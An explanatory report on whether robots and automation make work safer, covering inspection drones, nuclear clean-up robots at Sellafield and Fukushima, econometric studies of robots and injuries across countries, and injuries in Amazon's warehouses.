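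Legged robots can climb stairs, so they suit refineries, power stations and other sites built for people. They read gauges, take thermal images and detect leaks by sound. On most days these inspection rounds are fairly safe for a person, so using a robot may prevent few injuries. Robots help most where gas, radiation or high voltage makes even a single visit dangerous.

### When is it worth having AI read the pictures?

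A utility that flies drones along every power line will soon have more photographs than its engineers can look at. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) asked when it pays to replace people in visual tasks with computer vision, software that interprets images. They identified 414 such tasks in American businesses outside farming and asked people familiar with the work how accurate a system would have to be. If firms automated whenever a system cost less over five years than the labor it replaced, they would automate tasks that account for only 23 percent of the pay for visual work.

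The obstacle is the fixed cost, which Svanberg and colleagues assume is $1,765,000 to build a system and $242,840 a year to maintain it. Over five years at a 5 percent discount rate, that comes to about $2.87 million, excluding training images and computing time. Suppose an inspector costs an employer $100,000 a year and spends 30 percent of the time reading images. The system could save at most $136,000 per inspector over the five years, so the employer would need more than 20 inspectors to break even.

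Accuracy is expensive as well. In the cost formula that Svanberg and colleagues use, the error rate falls with the number of training images *n* roughly as

error rate ∝ *n*^(−0.12)

Halving the error rate therefore takes about 320 times as many images. In bridge inspection, a missed crack endangers the people who drive over the bridge, and its owner will not accept many misses. The formula is least certain above 95 percent accuracy, where the underlying data stop, and about 40 percent of the tasks need accuracy above that level.

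Falling prices change the result slowly. If the cost of a system fell by half every year from 2022, machines would be cheaper than workers for half of visual tasks by 2026. If it fell by 10 percent a year, they would still be cheaper for less than half in 2042. Sharing a system has a larger effect. One system that served the whole economy would be worthwhile for tasks that account for 88 percent of the pay for visual work. An inspection company that reads images for hundreds of bridge owners gets part of that benefit.

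Svanberg and colleagues also tried a "bare-bones" case with free data, free computing and a small engineering team, and the share rose to 49 percent. That case is more realistic now that general-purpose AI models can read photographs without special training. In the example above, an employer with six inspectors would break even under those conditions. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, puts the share worth automating within single firms at about 11 percent. The new model also lets firms automate part of a task, so the lower figure does not mean that AI has become more expensive. Most of the savings come from partial automation, in which people handle the cases that are hard for the software.

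### After the drone finds a defect

In October 2024, New York's drone team inspected the rivets under two steel truss bridges that were known to need repairs. The drones found the bad rivets. A crew still went under the bridges in a truck to fix them, but it spent less time there because it knew where to go.

How much danger a drone removes depends on how much of the work is inspection and how much is repair. In a hypothetical example, crews spend 100 hours a year under a bridge, 40 inspecting it and 60 repairing it. If drones cut the inspection hours by 60 percent, the total falls by only 24 percent, to 76 hours. If the drones' better pictures also reveal 40 percent more defects and repairs take proportionally longer, the total returns to 100. Early repairs may be smaller and prevent worse ones later, so drones could still make crews safer in the long run, and would probably make drivers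 safer.

The Thruway Authority judged safety by lane-closure hours, vehicles and personnel, which measure exposure to danger rather than injuries. Injury data would be of little use in a trial of this size anyway. At the construction industry's rate of 2.0 recorded cases per 100 full-time workers, a program that saved 10,000 hours of work a year would prevent about one injury every ten years.

Counts of avoided entries can also mislead if they include every drone flight. An agency might fly a drone every month under a bridge where it used to send a crew every two years. Over two years, the 24 flights replace one crew visit, though the extra flights may still be valuable.

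### Robots in nuclear clean-up

Nuclear clean-up gives better evidence on who bears the remaining danger, because operators measure each worker's radiation dose. Operators also have a strong reason to use robots, since some rooms are too radioactive for anyone to stay in for long.

Sellafield, a nuclear site in northwest England, first tested the four-legged robot Spot in a three-day trial in 2021. In 2023/24 it sent a customized Spot into one of its most contaminated areas, where people need full protective equipment, and in 2025 an operator controlled one from outside the site. Sellafield Ltd's *How are robot dogs helping clean up Sellafield?* says the robots map rooms and measure radiation, and the company now plans to use them routinely. It lists sending people in less often as a benefit but gives no number.

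People still do much of the routine work, such as taking hundreds of swabs from surfaces to check for contamination. Sellafield Ltd's *New robot swabbing technology trialled for the first time at Sellafield* describes a first trial of a robot that can do this. In another demonstration, engineers fitted a robotic arm to a glovebox, a sealed cabinet in which workers handle radioactive material through built-in gloves. Sellafield Ltd says some of the site's gloveboxes are up to 60 years old and contain sharp objects. The arm can handle these contents, so it could take over some of the dismantling as well as the inspection.

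At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, where three reactors melted down in March 2011, robots do more of the physical work. Radiation beside the fuel pool of reactor 2 reaches 3 to 5 millisieverts an hour, according to Jiji Press' *N-Fuel Removal from Fukushima No. 2 Reactor Pool Begins* (2026). People receive an average radiation dose of about 2.4 millisieverts a year from natural sources. Nuclear workers are normally limited to 100 millisieverts over five years, or an average of 20 a year. Someone standing beside the pool would receive 20 millisieverts in four to seven hours.

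The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), therefore uses a remote-controlled crane, which began lifting the pool's 615 fuel assemblies in June 2026. If the work required a total of 1,000 person-hours beside the pool, at 4 millisieverts an hour, TEPCO would need 200 workers to limit each person's dose to 20 millisieverts. TEPCO had already emptied the pools at reactors 4 and 3, but at reactor 3 it first spent several years clearing debris from the floor and preparing to remove the fuel, according to World Nuclear News' *Fuel transfer work begins at Fukushima Daiichi unit 2*.

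Removing the melted fuel is much harder. TEPCO has so far collected about 0.9 grams of an estimated 880 metric tons of fuel debris. On October 2, 2026, it began inserting a robotic arm into reactor 2, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026). The arm is 22 meters long, weighs 4.6 tons and moves on 18 axes. IRID, a Japanese research institute, had been working on it since 2017 (IRID, 2026). The arm will cut away rails and cables with water jets and scan the interior, and next year it will probably collect a few more grams of debris.

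Remote machines like the arm also depend heavily on people nearby. During summer tests, a motor in one of the arm's joints would not release and needed replacing, according to TEPCO (2026). The arm had not yet gone into the reactor building, so the fault delayed the work, but nobody had to go inside to fix it. An earlier attempt to collect debris used a simpler device, pushed into the reactor by a series of connected pipes. That attempt stopped in August 2024 because a contractor's crew had connected the pipes in the wrong order.

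Operators still steer most of these machines. *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입* (김, 2026) reports that the Japanese government and TEPCO plan to develop robots that AI controls directly to help decommission the Fukushima nuclear plant, including drones that survey buildings and arms that cut up pipes. The economy ministry plans to budget about 400 billion yen (roughly $2.5 billion) for related work. TEPCO does not expect to remove debris on a large scale until the 2037 financial year.

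### Who receives the radiation?

Workers' average dose at Fukushima Daiichi fell from 21.6 millisieverts in the financial year of the accident to 1.7 in the year to March 2026, according to Jiji Press' *53,000 Fukushima N-Plant Workers Receive High Radiation* (2026). Robots probably explain only part of this fall, because radioactive material has also decayed, crews have removed rubble and covered contaminated ground, and the emergency work has ended.

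The split of the dose between TEPCO's own staff and contractors' workers has changed even more. The table combines monthly figures from TEPCO's *Evaluation of the exposure dose of workers engaged in radiation work* (2026) with annual figures from TEPCO (2025) and the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *Exposure Dose Distribution of the Workers at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station* (2026). The shares in the last column come from multiplying each group's average dose by its number of workers.

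| Period | Average dose, TEPCO staff (mSv) | Average dose, contractors (mSv) | Contractors' share of total dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2011 (one month) | 31.53 | 14.15 | 38% |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 0.67 | 2.27 | 96% |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 0.51 | 1.91 | 97% |

In the emergency at Fukushima Daiichi, 150 of the 174 workers who received more than 100 millisieverts by March 2012 were TEPCO employees, according to the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *Exposure dose distribution of the workers at Fukushima Daiichi NPS* (2025). But by May 2011 contractors already had a higher average monthly dose than TEPCO's staff. In the latest full year, contractors made up 88 percent of the workforce and 641 of the 642 people who received more than 10 millisieverts. Both groups' doses fell from the year before, but the staff's fell faster, so the ratio of the average contractor dose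 to the average staff dose rose from 3.4 to 3.7.

These figures do not show that the lowest-paid workers receive the most radiation. The dose tables do not list pay or job, and "contractors" includes specialist engineers from large companies as well as laborers hired through several layers of subcontractors. The figures also do not show that robots moved the danger from staff to contractors, since contractors do most of the building and dismantling whether or not robots are used.

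The dose limit protects individuals, but employers can meet it by dividing the work among more people. A job that involves 100 millisieverts in total could give five workers 20 each or fifty workers 2 each. Radiation agencies usually assume that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, by about 4 percent per sievert (1,000 millisieverts) for adults, although the effect of small doses is uncertain. On that assumption, both arrangements cause the same expected harm, which only a robot, shielding or faster work would reduce. The site's total of 21 sieverts in the latest year would eventually cause about one extra cancer.

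By March 2026 the health ministry had recognized 17 illnesses among Fukushima workers as related to radiation at work, including eight cases of leukemia. At least two of the workers died. Jiji Press counts 53,145 workers who received more than 5 millisieverts in a year, the level at which a worker with leukemia may qualify for compensation. That figure appears to be a sum of yearly counts, so it probably includes many people more than once.

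## Do injuries fall where robots arrive?

To find out whether robots make work safer, economists compare injuries in places, industries or firms that gained many robots with injuries in those that gained few. Most find that nonfatal injuries fall. They disagree about deaths, which appear to have fallen in China and Europe but risen in the United States.

### Predicting where the robots are

The main source of data is the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade association that counts industrial robots by country and industry. It does not record which town or factory has them. Researchers therefore estimate an area's robot exposure from its mix of industries:

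robot exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × robots per 1,000 workers in that industry nationally)

Suppose carmakers have 50 robots per 1,000 workers and furniture makers have 1. A town with 20 percent of its jobs in cars and 5 percent in furniture has an exposure of 10.05, while a town with 2 percent in cars and 23 percent in furniture has an exposure of 1.23. If robots prevent injuries, the injury rate should fall faster in the first town as carmakers install more robots.

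A simple comparison could still mislead. Managers may buy robots because their plants are dangerous, as many did with Ohio's safety grants, and robots would then seem to cause injuries. *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by using robot adoption in nine European countries to predict adoption in the United States. If Italian and Swedish factories start using robots for a task, it is probably because robots have become better or cheaper, not because something has changed in Ohio. The paper combines the European figures with each American area's job mix in 1970, long before most of the robots arrived.

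The last step is a division. In their data, one unit of the European-based measure went with 0.495 fewer injuries per 100 workers, and with about 0.42 units more of actual US exposure. The estimated effect of one unit of US exposure is therefore

−0.495 ÷ 0.42 ≈ −1.2 injuries per 100 workers

This method, called two-stage least squares, works only if the industries that adopted robots in Europe had no other reason for their injury trends to differ in the United States. But competition from China may have closed the most dangerous plants in those industries, or firms everywhere may have bought other safer machinery along with their robots. Researchers can adjust for imports and check whether injuries were already falling before the robots came, but they cannot adjust for changes that nobody measured.

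The design also gives every plant in an area the same exposure, including plants with no robots. Because it compares areas, it misses any effect robots have on the whole country at once.

### American plants and German workers

Gihleb and colleagues used injury records that OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, collected from about 80,000 workplaces a year between 2005 and 2011, mostly larger sites in high-hazard industries. They compared commuting zones, which are groups of counties that each form a local labor market. Adding 1.34 robots for every 1,000 workers, which is one standard deviation of exposure, lowered the injury rate by 1.2 cases per 100 full-time workers, or 16 percent of the average.

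Exposure grew by only 0.37 robots per 1,000 workers over those years, so the estimated effect of that increase is about 0.33 injuries per 100 workers, less than 5 percent of the average.

The fall in injuries was confined to manufacturing, where a one-standard-deviation increase in robot exposure prevented 1.75 injuries per 100 workers. Transportation, trade and services had few industrial robots and showed no clear change, which supports the link between robots and the fall. Between 1996 and 2001, injuries had not been falling faster in the areas that later gained more robots.

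Robots seem to have prevented mainly the milder injuries. Cases that led to days off, lighter duties or a transfer fell by 0.84 per 100 workers, but cases with days off, counted separately, did not fall. A robot that takes over repetitive lifting might well have this effect, by preventing a sore shoulder that would have meant a week of light work.

Gihleb and colleagues estimate that the new robots prevented about 73,000 injuries a year. That figure is doubtful for two reasons. They apply the 0.33 drop to all 153.5 million people who worked in 2011, although they found a fall only in manufacturing. They then divide the result, 508,611 injuries, by seven years, but the injury rate is already annual, so a permanent drop of 0.33 would prevent that many injuries every year. The first problem makes their figure too high, and the second makes it too low. Applying the manufacturing estimate to the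 roughly 11.7 million Americans who worked in manufacturing in 2011 gives about 57,000 fewer injuries that year.

For Germany, the same researchers followed 6,228 people from 1994 to 2016 and assigned each person the robot exposure of their 1994 industry. People who later changed industries kept their original assignment, so the results do not depend on who stayed. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure lowered the chance of reporting a disability by 5 percent and the chance of having a very physical job by 4 percent. Both changes are small, and the drop in disability amounts to 0.3 percentage points from an average of 6.4 percent.

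### A very large effect in China

China's stock of industrial robots grew from 127,193 in 2013 to 756,527 in 2019, while serious workplace accidents fell by 82 percent and deaths by 51 percent. Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of exposure measure to Chinese cities and report in *Robots as Guardians* that one more robot per 1,000 workers was associated with 0.25 fewer accidents and 0.035 fewer deaths a year per 1,000 residents. By their calculation, robots account for roughly two-thirds of the fall in accidents and more than 70 percent of the fall in deaths.

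Chinese officials have reasons to hide accidents, so the researchers also looked at two sources that do not pass through local government. In a household survey from 2009 to 2015, a one-standard-deviation increase in robot exposure lowered the chance of an injury by 2.25 percentage points, according to VoxDev's *How robots have improved worker safety in China* (2025). People in cities with more robots also searched the web less often for how to certify a work injury or claim compensation. Because these sources agree, false reporting is unlikely to explain the whole result.

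The size of the effect on deaths is still hard to believe. The death rate fell from 0.0446 to 0.0218 per 1,000 people. If those rates apply to all 1.4 billion people in China, 71 percent of the fall is about 22,700 deaths a year. China added about 629,000 robots, so every 28 robots would have to prevent one death a year. To do that directly, each robot would have to remove all the risk of death that about 74 American roofers face at work.

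Welding and foundry robots cannot plausibly do this. More likely, the cities that gained robots also got newer factories, stricter inspections or fewer old workshops, and the exposure measure captured some of the benefit of those changes. The direction of the effect is therefore more credible than its size. VoxDev reports that the results hold when cities with many mining workers are excluded, so the closure of dangerous mines is probably not the main explanation.

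### Europe's uneven gains

*The impact of robots on workplace injuries and deaths* (De Simone, Guarascio and Reljic, 2025) examines manufacturing in the European Union from 2011 to 2019. It reports that a 10 percent increase in robot adoption reduces injuries by 1.96 percent and deaths by 0.066 percent. The reductions appeared only in high-tech industries and in countries with strong worker protections.

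Social Europe's *Robots Boost Workplace Safety, But Only in High-tech and Well-protected Economies* (2025), by the same researchers, covers 18 countries in more detail. The safety benefit was clearest in Finland, Denmark and Belgium, and weaker in a middle group that included Germany, France and Italy. Robots made no significant difference in seven countries with weaker unions and less support for the unemployed, such as Poland, Hungary and Greece. They also brought no improvement in low-tech manufacturing, where many accidents happen. The researchers suggest that firms competing on cost may use robots to speed up work while spending little on training.

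The units of these estimates are confusing. The regression coefficients are −0.196 for injuries and −0.00663 for deaths. Read as percentages, they imply that robots reduce injuries thirty times as much as deaths. ITIF (2025), a US technology think tank, reads them this way, reporting that 10 percent more robots in high-tech industries means 9.98 percent fewer injuries but only 0.22 percent fewer deaths. A later account by the researchers, IFR's *Do robots save lives and prevent workplace injuries?*, reports 4.3 percent fewer deaths and 3.2 percent fewer injuries, but doesn't state the increase in robots to which these figures refer.

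The coefficients may measure changes in the number of deaths and injuries per worker instead of percentage changes. If so, the coefficient for deaths would be tiny even if the proportional effect were large, because deaths are much rarer than injuries. Until the units are clear, the direction of the European results is safer to rely on than any of these percentages.

The researchers have also grouped the countries in two ways. Their later account uses the rights of works councils, the bodies that represent employees inside a firm, which moves Germany from the middle group to the one with the strongest effect. Both groupings suggest that robots help more where workers have a say in how managers use them. But with so few countries, anything else that Germany, Austria and the Nordic countries share could produce the same pattern.

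Two single-country studies also find that injuries fall. An Italian study published in April 2026 covers 2008 to 2018 and uses robot adoption in Japan and South Korea to isolate the effect of robots. It finds fewer fatal and nonfatal accidents, especially among men, and suggests that workers moved to less physically demanding tasks.

The most direct evidence comes from Denmark, where the economists Anders Humlum, Jakob Munch and Pernille Plato linked firms' robot purchases to their employees' health records. They could therefore see which employers had bought robots instead of inferring it from an area's industries. The Rockwool Foundation's *Industrial robots cause fewer occupational injuries, but more stress in the workplace* (2024) reports their finding that robots lowered the injury rate by 6.7 percent for the average worker in a physical job between 2000 and 2017. The benefit went mostly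 to production workers who had done heavy lifting before the robots came. Stress-related diagnoses rose by 28.1 percent after robots arrived, among many types of employees.

### More deaths in American states

*Automation and Diverging Health Risks* (Ang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) covers deaths as well as injuries in 33 US states from 1996 to 2010. The injury figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employer survey and the death figures from its national census. The average state had 1.74 robots per 1,000 workers, on a measure based on robot adoption in five European countries.

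A 10 percent rise in exposure lowered nonfatal injuries by 0.9 percent and raised deaths by 1.3 percent. As in the OSHA records, the decline was mainly in less serious injuries. Cases that led to lighter duties or a transfer fell by 2.4 percent, while cases with days off did not change significantly.

Ang and colleagues conclude that the growth in robots each year prevented about 33,000 injuries and caused 42 more deaths. They value the prevented injuries at $1.9 billion a year and the deaths at $262 million to $516 million, so the cost of the deaths offsets 14 to 27 percent of the benefit.

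Here, too, the researchers treated a change in an annual rate as a total for the whole period. Exposure rose by 1.35 robots per 1,000 workers between 1996 and 2010, and each extra robot per 1,000 workers added 0.332 deaths per 100,000 workers a year:

0.332 × 1.35 × 1,414 (hundreds of thousands of workers) ≈ 634 deaths

Ang and colleagues' estimate implies 634 more deaths and about 498,000 fewer injuries in 2010 alone than if exposure had stayed at its 1996 level. They divide the 634 by 15 years to get 42, which is better understood as the average amount by which the yearly number of extra deaths grew from one year to the next.

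The correction doesn't change the ratio of about 786 injuries prevented for each additional death. If a statistical life is worth $11 million, the benefits exceed the costs as long as preventing an average injury is worth more than $14,000. Ang and colleagues use $57,400, an average for all injuries. Since the number of the most serious injuries barely fell, the average prevented injury is probably worth less than that, and the net gain is probably smaller than they calculate.

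### Why do the results on deaths conflict?

| Place and period | Nonfatal injuries | Deaths at work |
|---|---|---|
| US workplaces in high-hazard industries, 2005–2011 | Fell in manufacturing | Not studied |
| 33 US states, 1996–2010 | Fell | Rose |
| Chinese cities, 2013–2019 | Serious accidents fell | Fell |
| Manufacturing in 18 EU countries, 2011–2019 | Fell | Fell |
| Italy, 2008–2018 | Fell | Fell |
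| Danish firms, 2000–2017 | Fell | No estimate |

Accidents involving robots can explain very little of the American increase. By one count, robots were involved in 41 deaths at US workplaces from 1992 to 2017. Even if that count missed many cases, the total would be far below 634 in a single year. Ang and colleagues found no significant rise in deaths from machinery, the category where a robot accident would most likely be recorded. Deaths involving tools, instruments and equipment did rise, but they make up only 28 of the 634.

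Vehicles account for 372 of them. Ang and colleagues note that some robot accidents may be recorded under vehicles, but the category also includes ordinary road crashes, which are far more common. Robots may instead have pushed people out of factories and into driving, which would also explain the contrast with the European Union, where the researchers looked only at manufacturing. A welder who loses a factory job and later dies in a truck crash would be counted in a state's total but not in the manufacturing figures.

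A rough calculation suggests that job changes alone cannot account for an increase this large. If factory workers with a fatal injury rate of 2.5 became truck drivers with a rate of 25.7, about 1.6 million of them would have to switch to produce 372 more deaths a year. That is over 40 percent of the number of full-time truck drivers in the United States today. Some workers surely did move into more dangerous jobs, and factories that produced more may have needed more freight.

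The estimate may also reflect other changes in those states. Deaths caused by people, plants, animals and minerals rose significantly with robot exposure, although industrial robots have little to do with them. The overall result also depends on which other factors the researchers adjust for. Each extra robot per 1,000 workers is associated with 0.136 more deaths per 100,000 workers when they adjust only for the population's age, sex and race, and that figure is not statistically significant. It rises to 0.332 when they also adjust for economic conditions and Chinese imports.

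Ang and colleagues checked whether death rates had already been rising between 1993 and 1996 in states that later gained more robots, and found no significant sign of it. But the check is too weak to rule out a steady trend strong enough to produce their entire result. Such a trend would have added only about 0.07 deaths per 100,000 workers in those three years for each robot per 1,000 workers gained later. Their estimate was 0.03, with a margin of error of about 0.17 in either direction. They can't rule out such a trend for nonfatal injuries either, although other studies support that result.

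Ling Li and Perry Singleton studied the severe and fatal accidents that OSHA inspects. In a 2021 version of their paper, one more robot per 1,000 workers reduced the accident rate by 15.1 percent between 2000 and 2007, with declines in accidents involving machinery and electricity. According to Ang and colleagues, a 2023 version found a small increase in deaths that was not statistically significant.

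Ang and colleagues discount this result, saying the records include only accidents involving three or more employees. But OSHA's rules at the time required employers to report every death, and the threshold of three applied to hospitalizations. The more important gap is that OSHA generally does not investigate crashes on public roads, so Li and Singleton's data cannot confirm or refute a rise in road deaths. The data give some reason to doubt that robots made factories deadlier.

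The American increase in deaths may still be real, but it rests on one study of 33 states, and most of the extra deaths are of a kind that factory robots do not obviously cause. The evidence for a fall in nonfatal injuries is much stronger and comes from several countries and from researchers who used different records.

### Safer tasks or fewer workers?

A factory that dismisses half its staff will probably have fewer injuries even if the work is no safer. Most of these studies avoid that problem by measuring injuries per worker. But that rate can also fall because the people with the most dangerous tasks have gone.

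A hypothetical plant has 20 welders, who suffer 15 injuries a year per 100 workers, and 80 packers, who suffer 5 per 100. Together they have 7 injuries a year, a rate of 7 per 100. If robots replace all the welders, the 80 packers still have 4 injuries a year, a rate of 5 per 100. The plant's injury rate falls by 29 percent even though the packers are no safer than before.

Luo and colleagues tried to separate these effects with the household survey. They divided the change in each city's injuries into three parts: safer work within the same occupations, movement into safer occupations, and people leaving work altogether. Nearly all the improvement linked to robots came from safer work within occupations. VoxDev reports that job losses explain only 1 percent of the effect on accidents and 1.7 percent of the effect on deaths. However, occupational categories are broad. If the plant listed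 welders and packers under one heading, such as "production workers," replacing the welders would look like safer work within an occupation.

The German and Danish studies are more convincing on this point because they follow the same people over time. Researchers can compare a worker who used to lift castings and now loads a robot with that worker's earlier record. In the European study, injuries still fell after the researchers accounted for changes in employment and in the mix of occupations. Robots therefore seem to make work safer for some people, as well as taking others out of it.

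These studies do not report separate injury rates for the people who repair robots and clear jams, so they cannot show whether those workers became safer too.

### Who benefits by age and education?

In China, older and less-educated workers gained the most. Injuries fell mainly among technicians, skilled production workers and others in physically demanding factory jobs, and hardly at all among senior professionals and service workers. If robots take over heavy or hazardous tasks, the people who used to do them should benefit most.

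Education may matter in the United States as well. Gihleb and colleagues cite research by Christian Gunadi and Hanbyul Ryu, who found that a 10 percent increase in robots per worker was associated with a reduction of about 10 percent in the share of low-skilled people who reported poor health. That effect is surprisingly large, given that most low-skilled Americans never work beside a robot, and it relies on people's own descriptions of their health.

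Age has a different effect in the American data. Ang and colleagues found that, from 1996 to 2010, 10 percent more robots reduced hospital stays for injuries by 4.8 percent among people aged 18 to 24, but by only 1 percent among those aged 55 to 65. The hospital records do not show whether an injury happened at work. The rise in workplace deaths that they estimated was concentrated among people aged 45 to 54 and those over 64.

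One explanation is that older workers benefit from robots only if they keep their jobs. A 58-year-old whose employer moves him from the foundry to a control panel will probably be safer. If he is dismissed, he may have to take whatever work he can get. The studies do not test this directly, and the Chinese survey and American hospital records measure different kinds of harm.

### Drugs, drink and stress

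Injury statistics don't include the harm that robots can do to people who lose their jobs or fear losing them. Gihleb and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation increase in robot exposure raised deaths from drug or alcohol abuse in American commuting zones by 10.5 percent. People also reported about half a day more of poor mental health each month. The study found no significant effect on suicides.

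The robots that arrived between 2005 and 2011 would have increased drug and alcohol deaths by about 3 percent. Around 41,000 Americans died of drug overdoses in 2011, so even without alcohol this could mean more than 1,000 extra deaths a year, well above any likely number of deaths that robots prevented at work. But the estimate needs caution because the paper's table gives an average of 390.6 drug and alcohol deaths per 100,000 people. That is about half the death rate from all causes, which cannot be right for a single year.

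Other researchers have found a similar pattern. Rourke O'Brien and colleagues used death certificates to estimate that a 10 percent increase in robots raised overdose deaths by 1.8 percent and suicides by 0.9 percent among men aged 45 to 54. In Ang and colleagues' hospital data, stays for opioid abuse rose by 3.2 percent in the same age group. Among people aged 18 to 24, stays for drug and alcohol abuse, suicide attempts and related conditions fell by 4.3 percent. An average for all ages would therefore hide much of the harm.

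The damage does not seem inevitable. Gihleb and colleagues found no significant effect of robots on Germans' mental health, although Ana Abeliansky and Matthias Beulmann found a decline using similar data. Robots caused no large job losses in Germany, where new service jobs made up for those lost in manufacturing and some factory workers retrained. In Denmark, stress rose among people whose employers had bought robots, so unemployment cannot be the only cause.

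### From fenced robots to AI-driven machines

All of these results are about industrial robots, mostly fixed arms that weld, paint, lift or assemble. The data end between 2010 and 2019. Factories have usually kept such robots behind fences, so much of their safety came from keeping people away from them. The robots also repeated the same movements, so engineers could more easily predict where someone could get hurt.

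Newer robots are spreading to workplaces where it is impractical to fence them off from people. Worldwide sales of professional service robots grew by 37 percent in 2021, according to *Automating physical tasks using AI-based systems in the workplace*, a policy brief from EU-OSHA, the European Union's workplace safety agency. Demand rose by 45 percent in logistics and 31 percent in cleaning. A mobile robot in a hospital corridor or a warehouse shares the floor with people, and if it learns its movements from data, nobody can list them all in advance. Robots can also change how fast people work, as in Amazon's warehouses, where they bring shelves to the people who pick the goods.

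The finding most likely to carry over to AI-driven robots is that people suffer fewer strains when a machine does the heavy lifting. This should hold as long as the machine does the task reliably and the employer does not replace the lifting with faster repetitive work. The European results suggest that employers in low-tech industries often do replace it that way, and many of the jobs that AI-driven robots are meant to enter, such as cleaning and packing, are more like work in those industries than work in electronics or pharmaceuticals.

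The effect will not stay the same size as more robots are added. In Gihleb and colleagues' linear estimate, each additional robot per 1,000 workers reduces injuries by the same amount, so adding about eight would reduce them to zero. Early robots probably took over the tasks that were easiest to fence off and worst for people's backs, so later ones may each prevent fewer injuries.

The studies also provide very little evidence about the deadliest jobs. Loggers, roofers and truck drivers worked with almost no industrial robots in these years, and Gihleb and colleagues' estimate for construction is too imprecise to rule out either a large fall or a large rise in injuries. Records from mines and logging companies are a better guide to how driverless trucks and felling machines affect injuries than averages from car factories.

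## How can automation create new injuries?

Robots can prevent more injuries than they cause and still hurt many people, but studies that compare regions or firms report only the net effect. The new injuries mostly happen in work that people still do, such as handling goods at a machine's pace, clearing jams and repairing equipment. Software can also push people to hurry in jobs without robots, such as delivering meals.

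### Fewer steps, more items

The best-studied example is Amazon, which employs 1.5 million people, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Amazon Has Now Deployed Over 1 Million Robots, Which Is Bad News*. In its warehouses without robots, workers often walk 10 to 20 miles a day on concrete to fetch goods, according to Anway. In its other warehouses, low wheeled robots carry racks of goods to people who stand at fixed stations.

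Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran studied injury records from 141 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* reports that robotic warehouses had 40 percent fewer severe injuries (those that made someone miss work) but 77 percent more non-severe ones. At those rates, robots would increase total injuries at any warehouse that started with more than about 52 non-severe injuries for every 100 severe ones (0.40 ÷ 0.77).

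Both results may be because workers no longer walk between shelves. Workers who stay at a station are less likely to fall or strain themselves with a heavy load. But walking gave their arms and shoulders time to recover and broke up the work. The table uses hourly targets that Anway takes from the New York Times and assumes a ten-hour shift with an hour of breaks.

| | Without robots | With robots |
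|---|---|---|
| Items per hour | About 100 | 300 to 400 |
| Seconds per item | 36 | 9 to 12 |
| Items per shift | 900 | 2,700 to 3,600 |

Candace Dixon, who filled racks at a robotic warehouse, had to scan and place an item every 11 seconds. She squatted to lift heavy goods and climbed a stepladder to reach the high shelves. After two months and nearly 100,000 items, she had bulging discs and chronic pain, which her doctor attributed entirely to the job.

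The timing of injuries also suggests that pace matters. Relative to cuts, fractures and bruises, sprains and strains increased more at robotic warehouses than at others around Black Friday and Amazon's Prime Day sale. The robots were there all year, so the surge in orders is a more likely cause than the machines. But this was not an experiment, because Amazon chose which warehouses got robots.

Burtch and colleagues also read thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. People at robotic sites described the work as less exhausting, but some had to pick two or three times as many items as workers elsewhere. Some reported burnout, and others said they would "zone out."

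In American factories, by contrast, robots mainly prevented milder injuries. A welding or lifting robot usually takes over the repetitive movement, whereas Amazon's wheeled robots took over the walking and left people to do the reaching, bending and lifting.

If the pace triples and non-severe injuries per worker rise by 77 percent, non-severe injuries per item fall by about 41 percent (1.77 ÷ 3 = 0.59). A company could therefore ship the same number of parcels with fewer of these injuries, while each remaining worker faced a higher risk. This calculation is rough because the figures for pace and injuries come from different sources.

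### Why Amazon and its critics disagree

| Who made the comparison | Year | Injuries counted | Robotic sites compared with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coalition of labor unions | 2019 | Days off, light duty or a transfer | 54% higher |
| Burtch and colleagues | 2016–2020 | Days off | 40% lower |
| Burtch and colleagues | 2016–2020 | No days off | 77% higher |
| Amazon | 2022 | All recordable cases | 15% lower |
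| Amazon | 2022 | Days off | 18% lower |

According to Anway, the union coalition reported 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at robotic sites, which implies about 5.1 at the other sites. The news organization Reveal had already found more serious injuries at robotic sites in company records from 2016 to 2019, according to the Strategic Organizing Center's *Amazon’s ‘Safe’ New Robot Won’t Fix Its Worker Injury Problem*, an article on the coalition's own site. Amazon replied that Reveal had mischaracterized its safety metric (Carrier Management, 2020).

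Part of the disagreement comes from definitions. If a worker with a sprained wrist spends two weeks on light duty, the coalition counts a serious injury and Burtch and colleagues count a non-severe one. Suppose a warehouse has three injuries with days off and three with light duty per 100 workers. After the changes that Burtch and colleagues estimate, it would have 1.8 with days off and 5.3 with light duty. Severe injuries would be down 40 percent by their definition, but serious injuries would be up 18 percent by the coalition's, which includes both kinds.

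The difference in definitions is probably too small to explain the whole gap. It would produce a 54 percent increase only if warehouses started with about four light-duty cases for every case with days off. The coalition also compared plain averages, so the result may partly reflect differences between sites in size, staffing or goods handled.

Amazon said that injury rates were lower at its robotic sites than at its other sites in 2022. According to the percentages GeekWire published, the rate was 15 percent lower for all cases and 18 percent lower for cases involving days off. The rate for the remaining cases must therefore have been lower too, so different definitions can't explain the conflict with a 77 percent increase. Amazon may have improved its robotic sites after 2020. Its averages may also favor those sites, because many warehouses without robots handle furniture and other bulky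 goods.

In October 2026 a coalition including the Teamsters union asked New York's labor department to investigate Amazon, according to the Teamsters' *COALITION DEMANDS NEW YORK DEPARTMENT OF LABOR INVESTIGATE AMAZON SAFETY VIOLATIONS* (2026). Union members at one New York warehouse have won a state investigation, according to Open Society Foundations' *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable*. An investigation of one warehouse may uncover hazards there, but it cannot show whether robots raise injury rates across the company.

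### Making warehouse work less repetitive

Amazon has redesigned some workstations so that people handle more goods between mid-thigh and mid-chest height, where lifting and reaching cause less strain. Its Sequoia system delivers containers at that height. The company has also changed where its software assigns goods for storage. These changes are sensible, but Amazon's account doesn't include injury rates from before and after them.

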